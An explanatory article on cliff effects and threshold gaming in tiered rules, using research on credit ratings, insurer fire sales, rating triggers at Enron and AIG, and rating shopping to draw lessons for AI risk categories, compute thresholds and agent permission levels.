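# Cliff effects and threshold gaming in AI risk categories and agent permission levels: evidence from credit ratings

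## What are cliff effects and threshold gaming?

A cliff effect is a large change in treatment that follows a small change in whatever a rule classifies. Cliff effects arise where a rule sorts something that differs by degree, such as the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, into a small number of tiers separated by thresholds. If costs or freedoms change sharply at a threshold, people on the less favorable side have a reason to cross it. Some will engage in threshold gaming, which means changing a product, a measurement or a description to cross the threshold without a matching change in risk. Economists have decades of evidence on both problems from credit ratings. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the safety policies of AI companies and the permission settings of AI agents now use tiers as well.

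### Why rules cut a continuous risk into tiers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which regulators compare some quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below one threshold in federal labour law and are exempt from its record-keeping duties, while banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $251 billion, but with a fixed threshold both banks know which rules apply to them, and the regulator doesn't have to argue each case separately.

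The quantity in the rule is also usually a proxy for the risk. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, thresholds tend to be based on what officials can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the danger. If the measure is only loosely tied to the risk, it can be changed without changing the risk.

Clear thresholds therefore have drawbacks, and in *The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in Regulatory Regimes*, Viswanathan proposes a way to judge whether the clarity justifies them. Two firms in nearly identical economic positions can face very different costs if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Viswanathan argues that when a firm can't control the attribute that triggers the rule, the cliff is both unfair and inefficient unless its benefit to society exceeds the penalty on the firm.

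### Static and dynamic cliffs

Bennett, Duponcheele and colleagues (2026), in *Capital cliffs in EU securitisation rules*, distinguish two forms of cliff in the amount of capital that banks must hold against securitisation risk. Securitisation is the pooling of loans into securities that investors can buy.

A static cliff occurs when a rule treats two nearly identical things differently at one moment. For example, two insurers in the EU might offer a bank the same protection against loan losses, but one has a parent company under EU supervision and the other has a parent under a foreign regime that the EU deems equivalent. A rule that recognises group support only for the first insurer creates a static cliff between them.

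A dynamic cliff occurs when a single item crosses a threshold over time. Under an earlier version of EU bank rules, a bank could lose the capital relief it had gained from an insurer's guarantee if the insurer's credit rating fell too low, even though the guarantee remained legally enforceable. Bennett and colleagues regard dynamic cliffs as the greater threat to financial stability, because ratings tend to fall when banks have the least room to respond. Several of them work in insurance or risk consulting, industries with an interest in softer triggers, but the distinction between types of cliff does not depend on their policy argument.

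A mathematically continuous rule can still behave like a cliff if it is so steep that a small change in risk causes a large change in treatment.

### The credit rating scale

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how able and willing a borrower is to meet its debts in full and on time. S&P Global's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default (*Guide to Credit Rating Essentials*, 2024). Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC. The default rates below are the average share of companies at each grade that defaulted within a year, for 1981 to 2024 (S&P Global, 2025).

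| Rating | Meaning, in brief | Default within one year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong capacity to pay | 0.00% |
| AA | Very strong capacity | 0.02% |
| A | Strong, somewhat exposed to the economy | 0.05% |
| BBB | Adequate, more exposed to the economy | 0.14% |
| BB | Facing major uncertainties, less vulnerable in the near term | 0.56% |
| B | Able to pay now, more vulnerable to bad conditions | 2.93% |
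| CCC to C | Vulnerable now, or close to default | 26.12% |

The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, which Moody's writes as Baa3. Ratings of BB+ and below are speculative grade, also known as high yield or junk, and a bond or company downgraded from investment grade to speculative grade is called a fallen angel. This is the best-known boundary on the scale, but the default rate rises much less across it than it does lower down. The rate quadruples from BBB to BB, an increase of less than half a percentage point because the BBB rate is so low, and rises by 23 points from B to the CCC and C grades.

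A grade also doesn't represent a fixed amount of risk. S&P Global describes its ratings as relative opinions that rank borrowers rather than measure their probability of default. Among companies rated B, 13.84% defaulted in 1991 and 0.25% in 2007. In 2002 the rate for BBB companies reached 0.99%, well above the long-run average for BB. A duty that starts at BB+ therefore depends on a borrower's rank, and the risk of default at that rank varies with the economy.

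Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds use the scale to limit what they may buy, investment bankers use it to price new debt, and companies consult it before they lend to a customer or accept a guarantee. Regulators have used it too. According to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency banned banks in 1936 from holding bonds below investment grade, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began to use ratings in its own rules in 1975. Where such rules or a fund's own limits apply, a downgrade may force the holder to sell.

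The company or government that issues debt usually pays for its rating, and the agency publishes the rating free of charge. S&P Global uses this issuer-pays model, which SEC staff (2025) call the primary business model of the agencies registered with the SEC. They say it creates a conflict of interest because an agency may give a better rating than the facts warrant to keep a client. Giving a better rating than the risk justifies is a form of rating inflation. The main alternative, in which investors subscribe, also creates conflicts, since an investor who buys new bonds may earn a higher yield if the bonds are rated low. S&P Global says its safeguards include separating analysts from the staff who negotiate fees and having committees vote on each rating.

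Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings from agencies on the SEC register at the end of 2023. With so few raters, a change of method at one of them can change many ratings in the same week. Bennett and colleagues note that downgrades of securitised debt came in dense clusters during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and that similar clusters followed later changes in agencies' methods. If regulation ties large consequences to each downgrade, a reassessment at one agency becomes a shock to the whole system. This is a form of correlated failure, in which many things fail, or many users withdraw them, at the same time because of a shared cause.

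### Tiers in AI

AI rules also use thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes 10<sup>25</sup>. A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10<sup>26</sup>, and a vetoed California bill used $100 million in training cost, as Bommasani and colleagues record. Leading developers have written safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Products that let an AI agent act on a person's behalf have permission levels, which separate the actions the agent may take alone from those that need a person's approval.

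### An invented example

Suppose a law gives every AI product a risk score from 0 to 100. If a product scores 50 or more, its developer must carry out audits and other duties that cost €400,000 in total. Below 50, there are no duties. More capable products score higher and sell better, so each extra point is worth €10,000 to the developer, up to the score the developer would have chosen without the law.

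| Score | Value of the product | Cost of duties | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | €490,000 | none | €490,000 |
| 50 | €500,000 | €400,000 | €100,000 |
| 70 | €700,000 | €400,000 | €300,000 |
| 88 | €880,000 | €400,000 | €480,000 |
| 89 | €890,000 | €400,000 | €490,000 |
| 95 | €950,000 | €400,000 | €550,000 |

Moving from 49 to 50 adds €10,000 of value and €400,000 of cost. A developer who would otherwise have chosen any score between 50 and 88 does better at 49. At 89 the two options pay the same, and from 90 upwards it is worth accepting the duties. In general, a developer does better below the line when the gain from crossing it is smaller than the jump in cost. If *s* is the score the developer would choose without the law, *b* the highest score below the line, *v* the value of a point and *C* the cost of the duties, this happens when *v*(*s* − *b*) < *C*. Here *C*/*v*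 is 40, so the threshold lowers the score of any developer who would otherwise have chosen a score up to 39 points above *b*.

Now suppose there are a hundred developers and that, without the law, one would sit at each score from 1 to 100. Once the law takes effect, the 39 developers from 50 to 88 move to 49. There are now 40 products just below the line, a cluster economists call bunching, and none from 50 to 88. The lawmakers would have expected a line at 50 to cover 51 products, but it covers 12, assuming the indifferent developer at 89 stays.

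How far the law falls short of its purpose depends on what the 39 developers did. If they removed risky features, their products are safer and they were not gaming the law, which has achieved part of its purpose at a cost of €7.8 million in forgone product value. If they found a more lenient test or rewrote the product's description, their products are as risky as before but no longer subject to the duties.

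A developer who relabels the product, changing only the measurement, keeps its full value, so relabelling is profitable whenever it costs less than €400,000, however high the true score. The developer at 95, who would have accepted the duties rather than weaken the product, now has as strong a reason to game the score as the developer at 50. A recorded 49 could then stand for a true risk of 49 or 95, so the developer would escape the duties and the regulator could no longer infer the true risk from the score.

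### Notches and bunching in tax records

The theory behind the example comes from the economics of taxation. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of the field, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a person's choice set changes, from notches, where its level changes. (In credit markets, a "notch" is one step on the rating scale.) A tax that charges a higher rate only on income above a cutoff creates a kink. If the higher rate applies to all income once it passes the cutoff, the tax creates a notch, because the bill jumps there. The tax article *Buenas Notches* gives the example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. People lose eligibility when their earnings exceed a certain threshold.

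Pakistan's income tax consisted of notches of this kind. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied the records of everyone who filed a personal return there between 2006 and 2008. Like the developer at 89, one taxpayer in their model is indifferent between stopping at the cutoff and earning the best available income above it. Everyone whose income without the notch would have fallen between the cutoff and that taxpayer's bunches at the cutoff, which leaves a gap in the income distribution just above it.

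The two economists call the range just above the cutoff a strictly dominated region, because a taxpayer there could work less and still take home more by dropping back to the cutoff. Its width is the jump in tax divided by the share of each extra rupee that the taxpayer keeps, the same calculation that gives 40 points in the invented example. The people who bunch at the cutoff come from a wider range, because earning more also takes effort, and some people above the region would gladly give up the extra income to avoid the extra work.

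Kleven and Waseem found both signs in the records of the self-employed: large, sharp bunching below every notch and missing taxpayers above it. Wage earners, who have less freedom to adjust or conceal their income, showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Kleven and Waseem's 2013 article, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, relies on both signs.

Yet about 90% of wage earners in the dominated regions, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, stayed there although a lower income would have left them better off. People with experience of filing were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many of the others did not understand the tax schedule. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without such frictions, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. A small amount of bunching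 below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is small, and bunching may grow as people learn where the threshold is.

Bunching alone also does not show whether people changed their behaviour or only what they reported. Kleven and Waseem compared the income on wage earners' tax returns with wages reported by third parties, which are harder to falsify, and estimated that about two-thirds of the response was real. The same tax system had another notch, where taxpayers whose self-employment income exceeded half of their total income paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. More people than expected were just under 50% and fewer were just over it, because they had shifted income from one category to the other.

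A 2008 reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks. This choice in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The heaps and holes at the old cutoffs disappeared. Kleven and Waseem found little or no bunching at the new kinks, not enough to distinguish from chance.

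## What happens when a credit rating falls below a threshold?

When an agency lowers a company's credit rating from BBB- to BB+, its opinion may have changed only slightly, but many bondholders then have a reason to sell at the same time. If the company has signed contracts that refer to its rating, it may also have to find large sums of cash within days. Taxpayers near a notch can often choose which side of it to be on, but a company has less control over its rating, and its bondholders have none.

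### From a downgrade to a sale

Insurers matter most here because they own so much corporate debt and their capital rules refer to ratings. US life insurers alone hold more than 20% of a corporate bond market worth about $12 trillion (Li, 2025, *Long Rates, Life Insurers, and Credit Spreads*). US regulators sort insurers' bonds into six classes and assign each class a risk factor. *Fire Sales, Fair Value Estimation, and Impairment Recognition of Downgraded Securities* (Koo, 2019) lists the factors in force at the time.

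| Class | Ratings | Risk factor | Charge on $10 million of bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA to A- | 0.0040 | $40,000 |
| 2 | BBB | 0.0096 | $96,000 |
| 3 | BB | 0.0390 | $390,000 |
| 4 | B | 0.0738 | $738,000 |
| 5 | CCC | 0.1696 | $1,696,000 |
| 6 | Below CCC | 0.1950 | $1,950,000 |

The charge and the long-run default rate both roughly quadruple between BBB and BB, so the factors are not obviously out of proportion to the risk. The cliff comes from the width of the classes. A bond downgraded two notches from BBB+ to BBB- keeps the same charge, but one more notch, to BB+, brings the whole increase.

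A higher capital charge lowers the insurer's risk-based capital ratio, which compares its capital with the required minimum. Selling the bond removes the charge. A 1996 model law also limits bonds below investment grade to 20% of an insurer's assets, but not every state adopted it. *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2010) adds that many states do not apply such limits to bonds that lose their investment-grade rating after purchase. For most insurers, the pressure to sell therefore probably comes more from the capital charge than from an outright ban.

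Koo found that a bond's regulatory class matters separately from its rating. The data cover 334,239 observations from 2014 to 2017, each recording one insurer's holding of one security in one year. Agencies downgraded 13% of the bonds, and about 30% of those bonds also moved to a worse regulatory class. Insurers were more likely to sell a downgraded bond promptly if its class worsened too. The difference was smaller among riskier bonds, which are harder to sell. Koo found signs that insurers that kept these riskier bonds tended to respond by valuing them generously in their accounts.

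Funds limited to investment grade have to sell too, and index funds have a reason to sell once their index drops a bond. The European Central Bank's *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (2020) reports that funds cut a bond's weight in their portfolios around a fall to speculative grade but not around other downgrades. It also reports that index providers use the average, the median or the lowest of the three main agencies' ratings, so a bond can be investment grade in one index and speculative grade in another. According to the same paper, 93% of passive bond funds hold a sample of their index rather than all of it, and funds can keep a bond for some time after it leaves the index. These differences spread the sales over weeks or months.

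The sellers then have to find buyers. Other insurers face the same capital rules, so they have little reason to buy. Pictet's *Catching fallen angels* points out that the high-yield market is also much smaller than the investment-grade market, though Pictet is an asset manager with a commercial interest in these bonds. Dealers buy some of the bonds. Momin's *Rising from the Ashes* finds that they absorb the excess supply just after the downgrade, while prices are low. Prices recover as the dealers gradually sell the bonds to new investors.

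### Evidence that forced sales lower prices

Downgrades often coincide with bad news about the company, so a fall in price does not by itself show that the rules did harm. Later price changes are more informative. If the price fell because the company is weaker, it should stay down. If it fell because many owners want to sell and few investors are free to buy, it should rise again as other buyers arrive, giving early buyers a profit.

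Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011), in *Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market*, looked for this pattern in insurers' transaction records. Their first draft, *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (2009), covers 1,179 bonds that fell to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. Starting 20 weeks before each downgrade, they estimated how much the bond's price moved beyond what interest rates, credit spreads and the stock market would explain. By this measure, the median bond had lost about 10% two weeks before the downgrade and stayed near that level until four weeks after it. Twenty weeks after the downgrade, the loss had shrunk to about 2%. An investor who bought in the first five weeks after the downgrade and sold in weeks 16 to 20 would have made about 6%.

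The draft compares these bonds with 1,273 others that agencies downgraded only as far as BBB-. Those downgrades were also bad news, but they gave owners no new capital charge to avoid. The BBB- bonds lost between 3.5% and 3.9% and did not recover. Large sales unconnected with a downgrade caused no comparable dip either, which counts against the view that any large sale of an illiquid bond would have the same effect.

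Ellul and colleagues then asked which insurers sold. Supervisors can intervene when an insurer's risk-based capital ratio falls below 2, so insurers with low ratios are the least able to keep a downgraded bond. Among property insurers, the average chance of selling a given bond within about five weeks was 9.5%. An insurer at the 75th percentile of the capital ratio was 1.8 percentage points less likely to sell than one at the 25th. In the first five weeks, the median price loss was 14.11% on bonds whose owners had low capital ratios and 7.89% on bonds whose owners had high ones. Most of that gap had closed after week 11.

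Insurers kept most of their downgraded bonds, holding about 31% of the typical issue just before the downgrade and 23% two quarters later. Ellul and colleagues argue that even modest selling can move the price a lot when most of the natural buyers are under the same rule. They also found a weak spillover to other speculative-grade bonds owned by the affected insurers. Those bonds fell by about 1.5% and then mostly recovered, although nothing had happened to the companies that issued them.

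### Evidence that most of the fall is news

Ambrose and colleagues doubted that forced selling caused much of the fall in bond prices. They used share prices to separate its effect from the effect of new information. Rules that restrict holding junk bonds seldom restrict holding shares, so if a company's share price doesn't react to a downgrade, investors probably learned nothing new from it. If forced selling lowers prices, that company's bonds should still fall.

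Ambrose and colleagues studied "fallen angels", bonds that lost their last investment-grade rating, between 1995 and 2008. They used the issuer's share price to judge whether a downgrade was news. Of the 1,055 bonds whose issuers had listed shares, 774 saw no significant share-price reaction and 233 saw a significant fall. Insurers sold fallen angels heavily. Those that landed at BB+ changed hands 1.37 times a month on average, against 0.36 for all bonds with that rating. Bond prices fell by 11.69% relative to the market when the downgrade was bad news, but by only 1.30% when it was no news, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Ambrose and colleagues concluded that the insurers' selling put negligible pressure on prices. They argued that dealers had no reason to demand a discount if everyone knew that the insurers were selling because of a rule and not because they had private information.

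Ambrose and colleagues also repeated Ellul and colleagues' reversal test, dividing the bonds into the same two groups. Only the bad-news bonds fell in price and then recovered. They thought this suggested that investors may overreact to bad news and later correct themselves.

Thin trading weakens the result for the no-news group. In the months before the downgrade, the typical bond in that group did not trade on 98% of days. To calculate a price change, the researchers needed one sale in the two weeks before the downgrade and one in the two weeks after it. Only 67 companies qualified, or 44 under a stricter definition of "no news". The researchers could easily miss a moderate effect in a sample that small.

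The European Central Bank reached a similar view by studying credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. Swap premiums generally rose before the first agency moved a company to speculative grade and reacted little immediately afterwards. They fell part of the way back once the company had lost its last investment-grade rating, which the bank took as a sign that the company's securities were undervalued at that point. However, forced sales of a company's bonds affect swap premiums only indirectly, so the premiums are better evidence of when news arrives than of how much pressure the sales create.

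The bank cites 20 years of Moody's data in which nearly a quarter of companies that lost their investment-grade rating later regained it, almost half stayed in the high-yield category and 12% defaulted. Companies tend to issue fewer bonds after such a downgrade, and some hurry to borrow before it.

### What could reconcile the studies

The studies disagree partly because they date the downgrade differently. Ellul and colleagues date it from the first agency to act, while Ambrose and colleagues date it from the last. Ambrose and colleagues also compare prices just before that date with prices just after it. In Ellul and colleagues' data, the median bond was down about 10% both two weeks before the downgrade and four weeks after it, so a comparison over such a short window would find almost no change, even if selling pressure caused most of the loss. Insurers were already net sellers about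 20 weeks before the downgrade, so some of the early repricing that the European Central Bank observed may reflect sales in anticipation of the rule.

Timing doesn't explain why the no-news bonds failed to rebound. But overreaction, the rival explanation, would not make bonds fall further when their owners are short of capital, unless those owners happened to hold the bonds with the worst news.

The studies also agree more about the typical bond than their conclusions suggest. A 2009 version of the first paper's abstract, *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, states that many bonds show no strong price response to a downgrade, and that the declines and rebounds appear among bonds that regulation makes insurers likely to sell. In the published version, Ellul and colleagues add that the effects seem larger when insurers are in distress and other buyers have little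 capital to spare. The average effect can therefore be small even if the effect in a bad year is severe. The European Central Bank found some illiquidity after downgrades during the pandemic, and it similarly warns that past data may be a poor guide to a crisis with many downgrades at once.

Newer research supports the view that sales can move prices without any news. *Whose asset sales matter*, a 2024 Bank of England working paper, uses records of bond trades by all types of UK financial firms in 2019 and 2020. It identifies firms that were selling many assets at once and so probably needed cash, whatever they thought of a particular bond. When this selling pressure went from very low to very high, a bond's price fell by 0.25%, and the effect was gone after five weeks. Prices fall far more around downgrades, but the paper measures ordinary selling by firms with different needs, whereas a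 rating threshold gives many owners the same reason to sell the same bond.

The threshold can also distort prices before a downgrade. *Exorbitant Privilege?* (2025), a study of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, finds that risky companies just above the investment-grade line could borrow unusually cheaply from 2009 to 2019. The purchases led investors who could hold only investment-grade bonds to look for higher yields, and the riskiest of those bonds offered the most. A rule that forces sales below the line can therefore increase demand just above it, which leaves more debt at risk of being downgraded below the line.

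Insurers sometimes respond to a downgrade by selling other bonds instead. *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues, 2015) examines downgraded securitised debt during the financial crisis. Insurers that could keep these securities on their books at the original cost were less likely to sell them than insurers that had to record market prices. Those using original cost instead improved their capital position by selling unrelated bonds that had risen in value. The accounting rule prevented some forced sales of downgraded debt but moved selling pressure to another market.

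### Rating triggers at Enron and AIG

A rating trigger can also expose a company to its own rating. This is a contract clause that lets the other party demand payment, collateral or some other action if the rating falls to a stated level. Such a clause protects one lender at little cost, but if many contracts contain one, a single downgrade can set off all the demands at once, just when the company finds it hardest to borrow.

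Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in late 2001, had several rating triggers in its contracts. Manso (2011) recounts in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* how its failure exposed a gap in the way rating agencies dealt with triggers. A few days after the collapse, Standard & Poor's (now S&P Global) explained that its ratings did not usually take triggers into account, because "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". This policy gave two otherwise identical companies the same rating even if one was riskier because it alone had to repay its lenders after a downgrade. Standard & Poor's reversed its position in 2004. In a 2002 Moody's survey of US companies, 87.5% of those that replied reported triggers in their contracts. Moody's began to require companies to disclose their triggers and show that they could survive if lenders used them.

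American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, shows how much money such clauses can involve. Its financial products unit had sold credit default swaps that guaranteed the value of securities backed largely by mortgages and other loans. The contracts required AIG to post collateral if those securities lost value or if its own rating fell. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reproduces the company's estimate from the end of July 2008. A downgrade to A+ by Standard & Poor's and A1 by Moody's would let the other parties demand up to about $13.3 billion in collateral, and one more notch would add about $1.2 billion. The first of these thresholds is five notches above the bottom of investment grade. A contract can put a threshold anywhere on the scale, including at ratings that indicate very little risk of default.

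*Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, is the main official account of AIG's 2008 crisis. Rating agencies had already downgraded AIG in May 2008, and losses on its investments and swaps used up an estimated $9.3 billion of its cash in July and August. The agencies downgraded AIG again on September 15, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. AIG then needed another $20 billion for collateral and for payments to end contracts. More and more firms refused to trade with it, and insurance regulators stopped its subsidiaries from lending to the parent company. The next day, September 16, the Federal Reserve authorized a loan of up to $85 billion.

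The FCIC, the official commission of inquiry into the crisis, records that both Standard & Poor's and Moody's had warned beforehand of possible downgrades. Downgrades would trigger new collateral calls and "liquidity puts", which oblige a firm to buy securities back from investors.

By late 2008 AIG had borrowed so much from the Federal Reserve that the loan threatened to cause another downgrade. The Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred shares so that AIG could repay part of the loan, a step that the GAO calls critical to keeping its ratings. To deal with the triggers more directly, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $24.3 billion to a new entity that bought the securities AIG had guaranteed, and in return the sellers agreed to cancel the swaps.

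AIG had problems besides its triggers. It had lent out securities owned by its insurance subsidiaries and invested the cash it received in mortgage debt. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the losses on this business at $21 billion or more. AIG might have needed help even without the triggers, but the triggers turned a gradual deterioration into a demand for cash that it could not meet.

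### When a downgrade helps to justify itself

AIG's downgrade weakened the company, which made the downgrade look more accurate. In an extreme case, either rating could turn out to be correct. Suppose a company pays €50 million a year in interest with an investment-grade rating and €90 million with a junk rating. Its chance of default over five years is 3% at the lower cost and 15% at the higher one. An agency gives an investment-grade rating to any company whose chance of default is below 10%. The company qualifies for investment grade if the agency leaves its rating alone, but a downgrade would raise its chance of default enough to justify the junk rating.

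Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, models this circularity formally. A company's cash flow varies at random, and its interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners default when cash flow falls to a level they choose, *D*. With two possible ratings, the agency chooses a level of cash flow, *H*, below which the company gets the lower one. The agency is unbiased and aims only for accuracy, so it sets *H* where the chance of default within a given period reaches a fixed limit.

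Raising either level raises the other. If the agency raises *H*, the company spends more time paying the higher interest rate, so its owners default sooner and *D* rises. If *D* rises, default becomes more likely at any given cash flow, so an accurate agency must raise *H*. In equilibrium, each level is the best response to the other, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Manso calls the one with the lowest levels the soft equilibrium and the one with the highest the tough equilibrium. The ratings are accurate in both, but the company defaults sooner in the tough one.

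In the numerical example in the 2011 draft, the company's cash flow tends to return to an average of 1. Its yearly interest after tax is 0.75 with the higher rating and 1.3 with the lower one, and bankruptcy destroys a fifth of its value. The expected cost of bankruptcy is close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's value in the tough one. The trigger is harsh because the lower rating pushes interest above average cash flow, so the 10% shows what can happen and is not an estimate for ordinary companies. Manso's model has only one equilibrium if cash flow follows a standard random process with no tendency to return to an average, or if interest doesn't depend on the rating.

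When there are several equilibria, a small shock can have a large effect. A slight rise in interest rates may eliminate the soft equilibrium and leave only the tough one. Then either the agency has to lower the rating by several notches or the company defaults at once, even though its business has barely changed. Analysts call this a credit-cliff dynamic. Both the company's actual risk and the way others treat it change abruptly.

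Some of the model's implications contradict common criticisms of the agencies. The stress tests that Moody's adopted after Enron could do harm, because a company that would have survived with its old rating might fail the test and be downgraded. A small fee that the company pays while it stays solvent could help by giving the agency a reason to prefer the soft equilibrium. Manso acknowledges that fees can also bias ratings, and cites evidence that agencies hesitate to downgrade companies with triggers, which is one way ratings become inflated. The model also takes the company's cash flow as given. If managers could respond to easy ratings by making worse investments, the tough equilibrium might be better.

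The outcome also depends on which agency's rating the contract uses. When two agencies compete, only the tough equilibrium is possible if the interest rate depends on the lower rating, because either agency can bring it about alone, and only the soft equilibrium is possible if the rate depends on the higher rating. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts with rating triggers, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

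## Are credit ratings inflated near the thresholds that matter?

A company has good reason to keep its rating at BBB- or higher if falling below would mean more expensive loans, collateral demands or forced sales of its bonds, and the agency that rates it usually depends on its fees. Several studies have found that agencies are more generous just above this line than elsewhere on the scale. But the most damaging evidence of rating inflation comes from the top of the scale, where agencies gave AAA ratings to securities built from mortgages and other debt.

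A rating can be too high because the company made its accounts look better than they are, because it picked a lenient agency, or because the agency graded more generously than its own analysis supported. A company can also keep its rating honestly, by borrowing less. Even when every rating is accurate, investors can undermine a rule based on ratings by buying the riskiest bonds that a tier allows.

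### Companies that steer by the rating

Kisgen (2006), in *Credit ratings and capital structure*, found that companies close to an upgrade or downgrade issue less debt relative to equity than other companies do. One of the tests counts a company as close to a change if its rating has a plus or minus sign. Gomes (2020), in the master's thesis *The Impact of Credit Ratings on the Decision-making Process behind Capital Structures*, puts Kisgen's effect at about 1% of a company's assets a year. Gomes repeated the test on 14,037 annual observations of US companies from 2001 to 2017 and found an effect of only 0.3%, mainly from companies with a minus sign. The effect disappeared in a second test, which ranked companies by financial strength within each notch.

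The cause is also open to dispute. In *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?*, Kemper and Rao (2013) argue that concern for ratings explains borrowing better in some groups of companies than in companies generally. According to Gomes, they also suggest that a company rated B- may borrow little because it is in distress and can't raise more debt, regardless of how much it cares about its rating.

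A change of method at Moody's made it easier to separate the effects of a company's rating from the effects of its finances. Moody's adjusts reported debt for items such as pension shortfalls and leases before it calculates leverage, which measures how heavily a company relies on debt. In 2006 it revised three of these adjustments, so some companies moved nearer to a downgrade or further from one although their finances had not changed. *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings* (Kisgen, 2012) found that companies with underfunded pensions tended to gain from the revision. Those that gained most issued more debt in the following year, by about 6% of their capital, and their assets grew by 9% more than those of companies without such a gain.

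Kisgen also looked at Moody's adjustments over a longer period. For every 1% that Moody's added to the leverage of a company rated between BBB and BB, the company issued 0.6% less debt the next year. In many of the tests, companies further from the investment-grade line did not react.

Borrowing less to protect a rating reduces risk, so it is not threshold gaming. Gaming is harder to rule out for the companies with underfunded pensions. They borrowed more because the measure had changed, and a company could then have more debt at the same rating.

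Since the financial crisis, S&P has regularly published the financial ratios that might lead it to downgrade a company. In 2011, for example, its limits for the hotel company Marriott, rated BBB, were debt of no more than 3.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and operating cash flow of at least 25% of debt. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) compares such limits, taken from more than 20,000 reports issued between 2008 and 2020, with the ratios that 1,331 companies later recorded. The companies bunched at the limit or just inside it, with noticeably fewer just outside. The pattern was strong for the cash-flow ratio and weaker for the debt-to-earnings ratio. Huang and colleagues found no bunching at invented limits set at the average for companies with the same rating in the same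 industry.

They interpret the bunching as discipline. Companies with little room to spare went on to issue less debt and increase their earnings, and those with investment-grade ratings also paid shareholders less. As with Pakistan's taxpayers, though, bunching alone can't show how much of the change was real and how much was in the reporting.

Studies of companies on negative credit watch, where an agency has warned of a possible downgrade, suggest that companies' reporting plays some part. Hill, Korczak and Wang (2019), in *The use of earnings and operations management to avoid credit rating downgrades*, found that companies that managed their earnings were more likely to escape the downgrade, and that they tended to combine accounting judgements with changes to their operations. *Do Firms Manage Earnings to Influence Credit Ratings?* reports that the accounting entries most open to managers'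 discretion raised profits more during the watch than before or after it. The effect was larger at companies with stronger reasons to avoid a downgrade. This timing is hard to explain innocently, but both studies cover threatened downgrades in general, not only those that would have taken a company below investment grade.

S&P does not strictly enforce its published limits. It downgraded a company or lowered its outlook within a year after about 32% of breaches, compared with 15% of cases without a breach. Huang and colleagues also found that S&P gave more leeway to companies that accounted for a larger share of the new bonds it rated in their industry, and to companies in industries where its rival Fitch had a larger market share. Both patterns suggest that commercial pressure affects where S&P sets its limits.

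### Choosing the agency

Rating shopping means seeking opinions from several agencies and using the most favorable. It inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies judge the same bond independently, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer publishes only the best of the three ratings, that rating will be 0.85 notches too high on average. If the bond is harder to analyze and the standard deviation is two notches, the bias doubles to 1.7 notches.

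Economists developed formal models of ratings shopping after the financial crisis. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) summarises two of them. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, issuers have more reason to shop as products become more complex. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, naive investors give agencies a reason to inflate ratings, and a second agency makes the problem worse because issuers can then shop between the two.

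Rules can make shopping harder by specifying which rating counts. The most common rule for US corporate bonds was to use the lower rating if a bond had two and the middle one if it had three. Suppose the bond in the example with errors of one notch deserves BB+, so it qualifies as investment grade only if its rating is at least one notch too high. The table gives its chance of qualifying under different rules.

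| Rating that counts | Chance that the BB+ bond qualifies |
|---|---|
| The only rating | 16% |
| The best of three | 40% |
| The lower of two | 2.5% |
| The middle of three | 7% |

The common rule is much stricter than letting the issuer choose, but it still gives issuers a reason to buy a third rating, because the extra rating can raise the bond's official grade and cannot lower it.

Bongaerts and colleagues tested whether issuers use this option. Between 2000 and 2008, Moody's and S&P both rated almost all large US corporate bonds, and Fitch typically supplied the third rating. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating could break the tie. These bonds were about twice as likely as others to gain a Fitch rating. If Fitch rated the bond investment grade, its yield spread (the extra interest it pays over government debt) was about 0.41 percentage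 points lower than if Fitch rated it speculative grade.

A new Fitch rating had no detectable effect on spreads away from the threshold. Fitch's ratings also added nothing to Moody's or S&P's in predicting defaults a year ahead. Issuers near the threshold therefore seem to have wanted a Fitch rating more for the tier it could put them in than for the information it provided.

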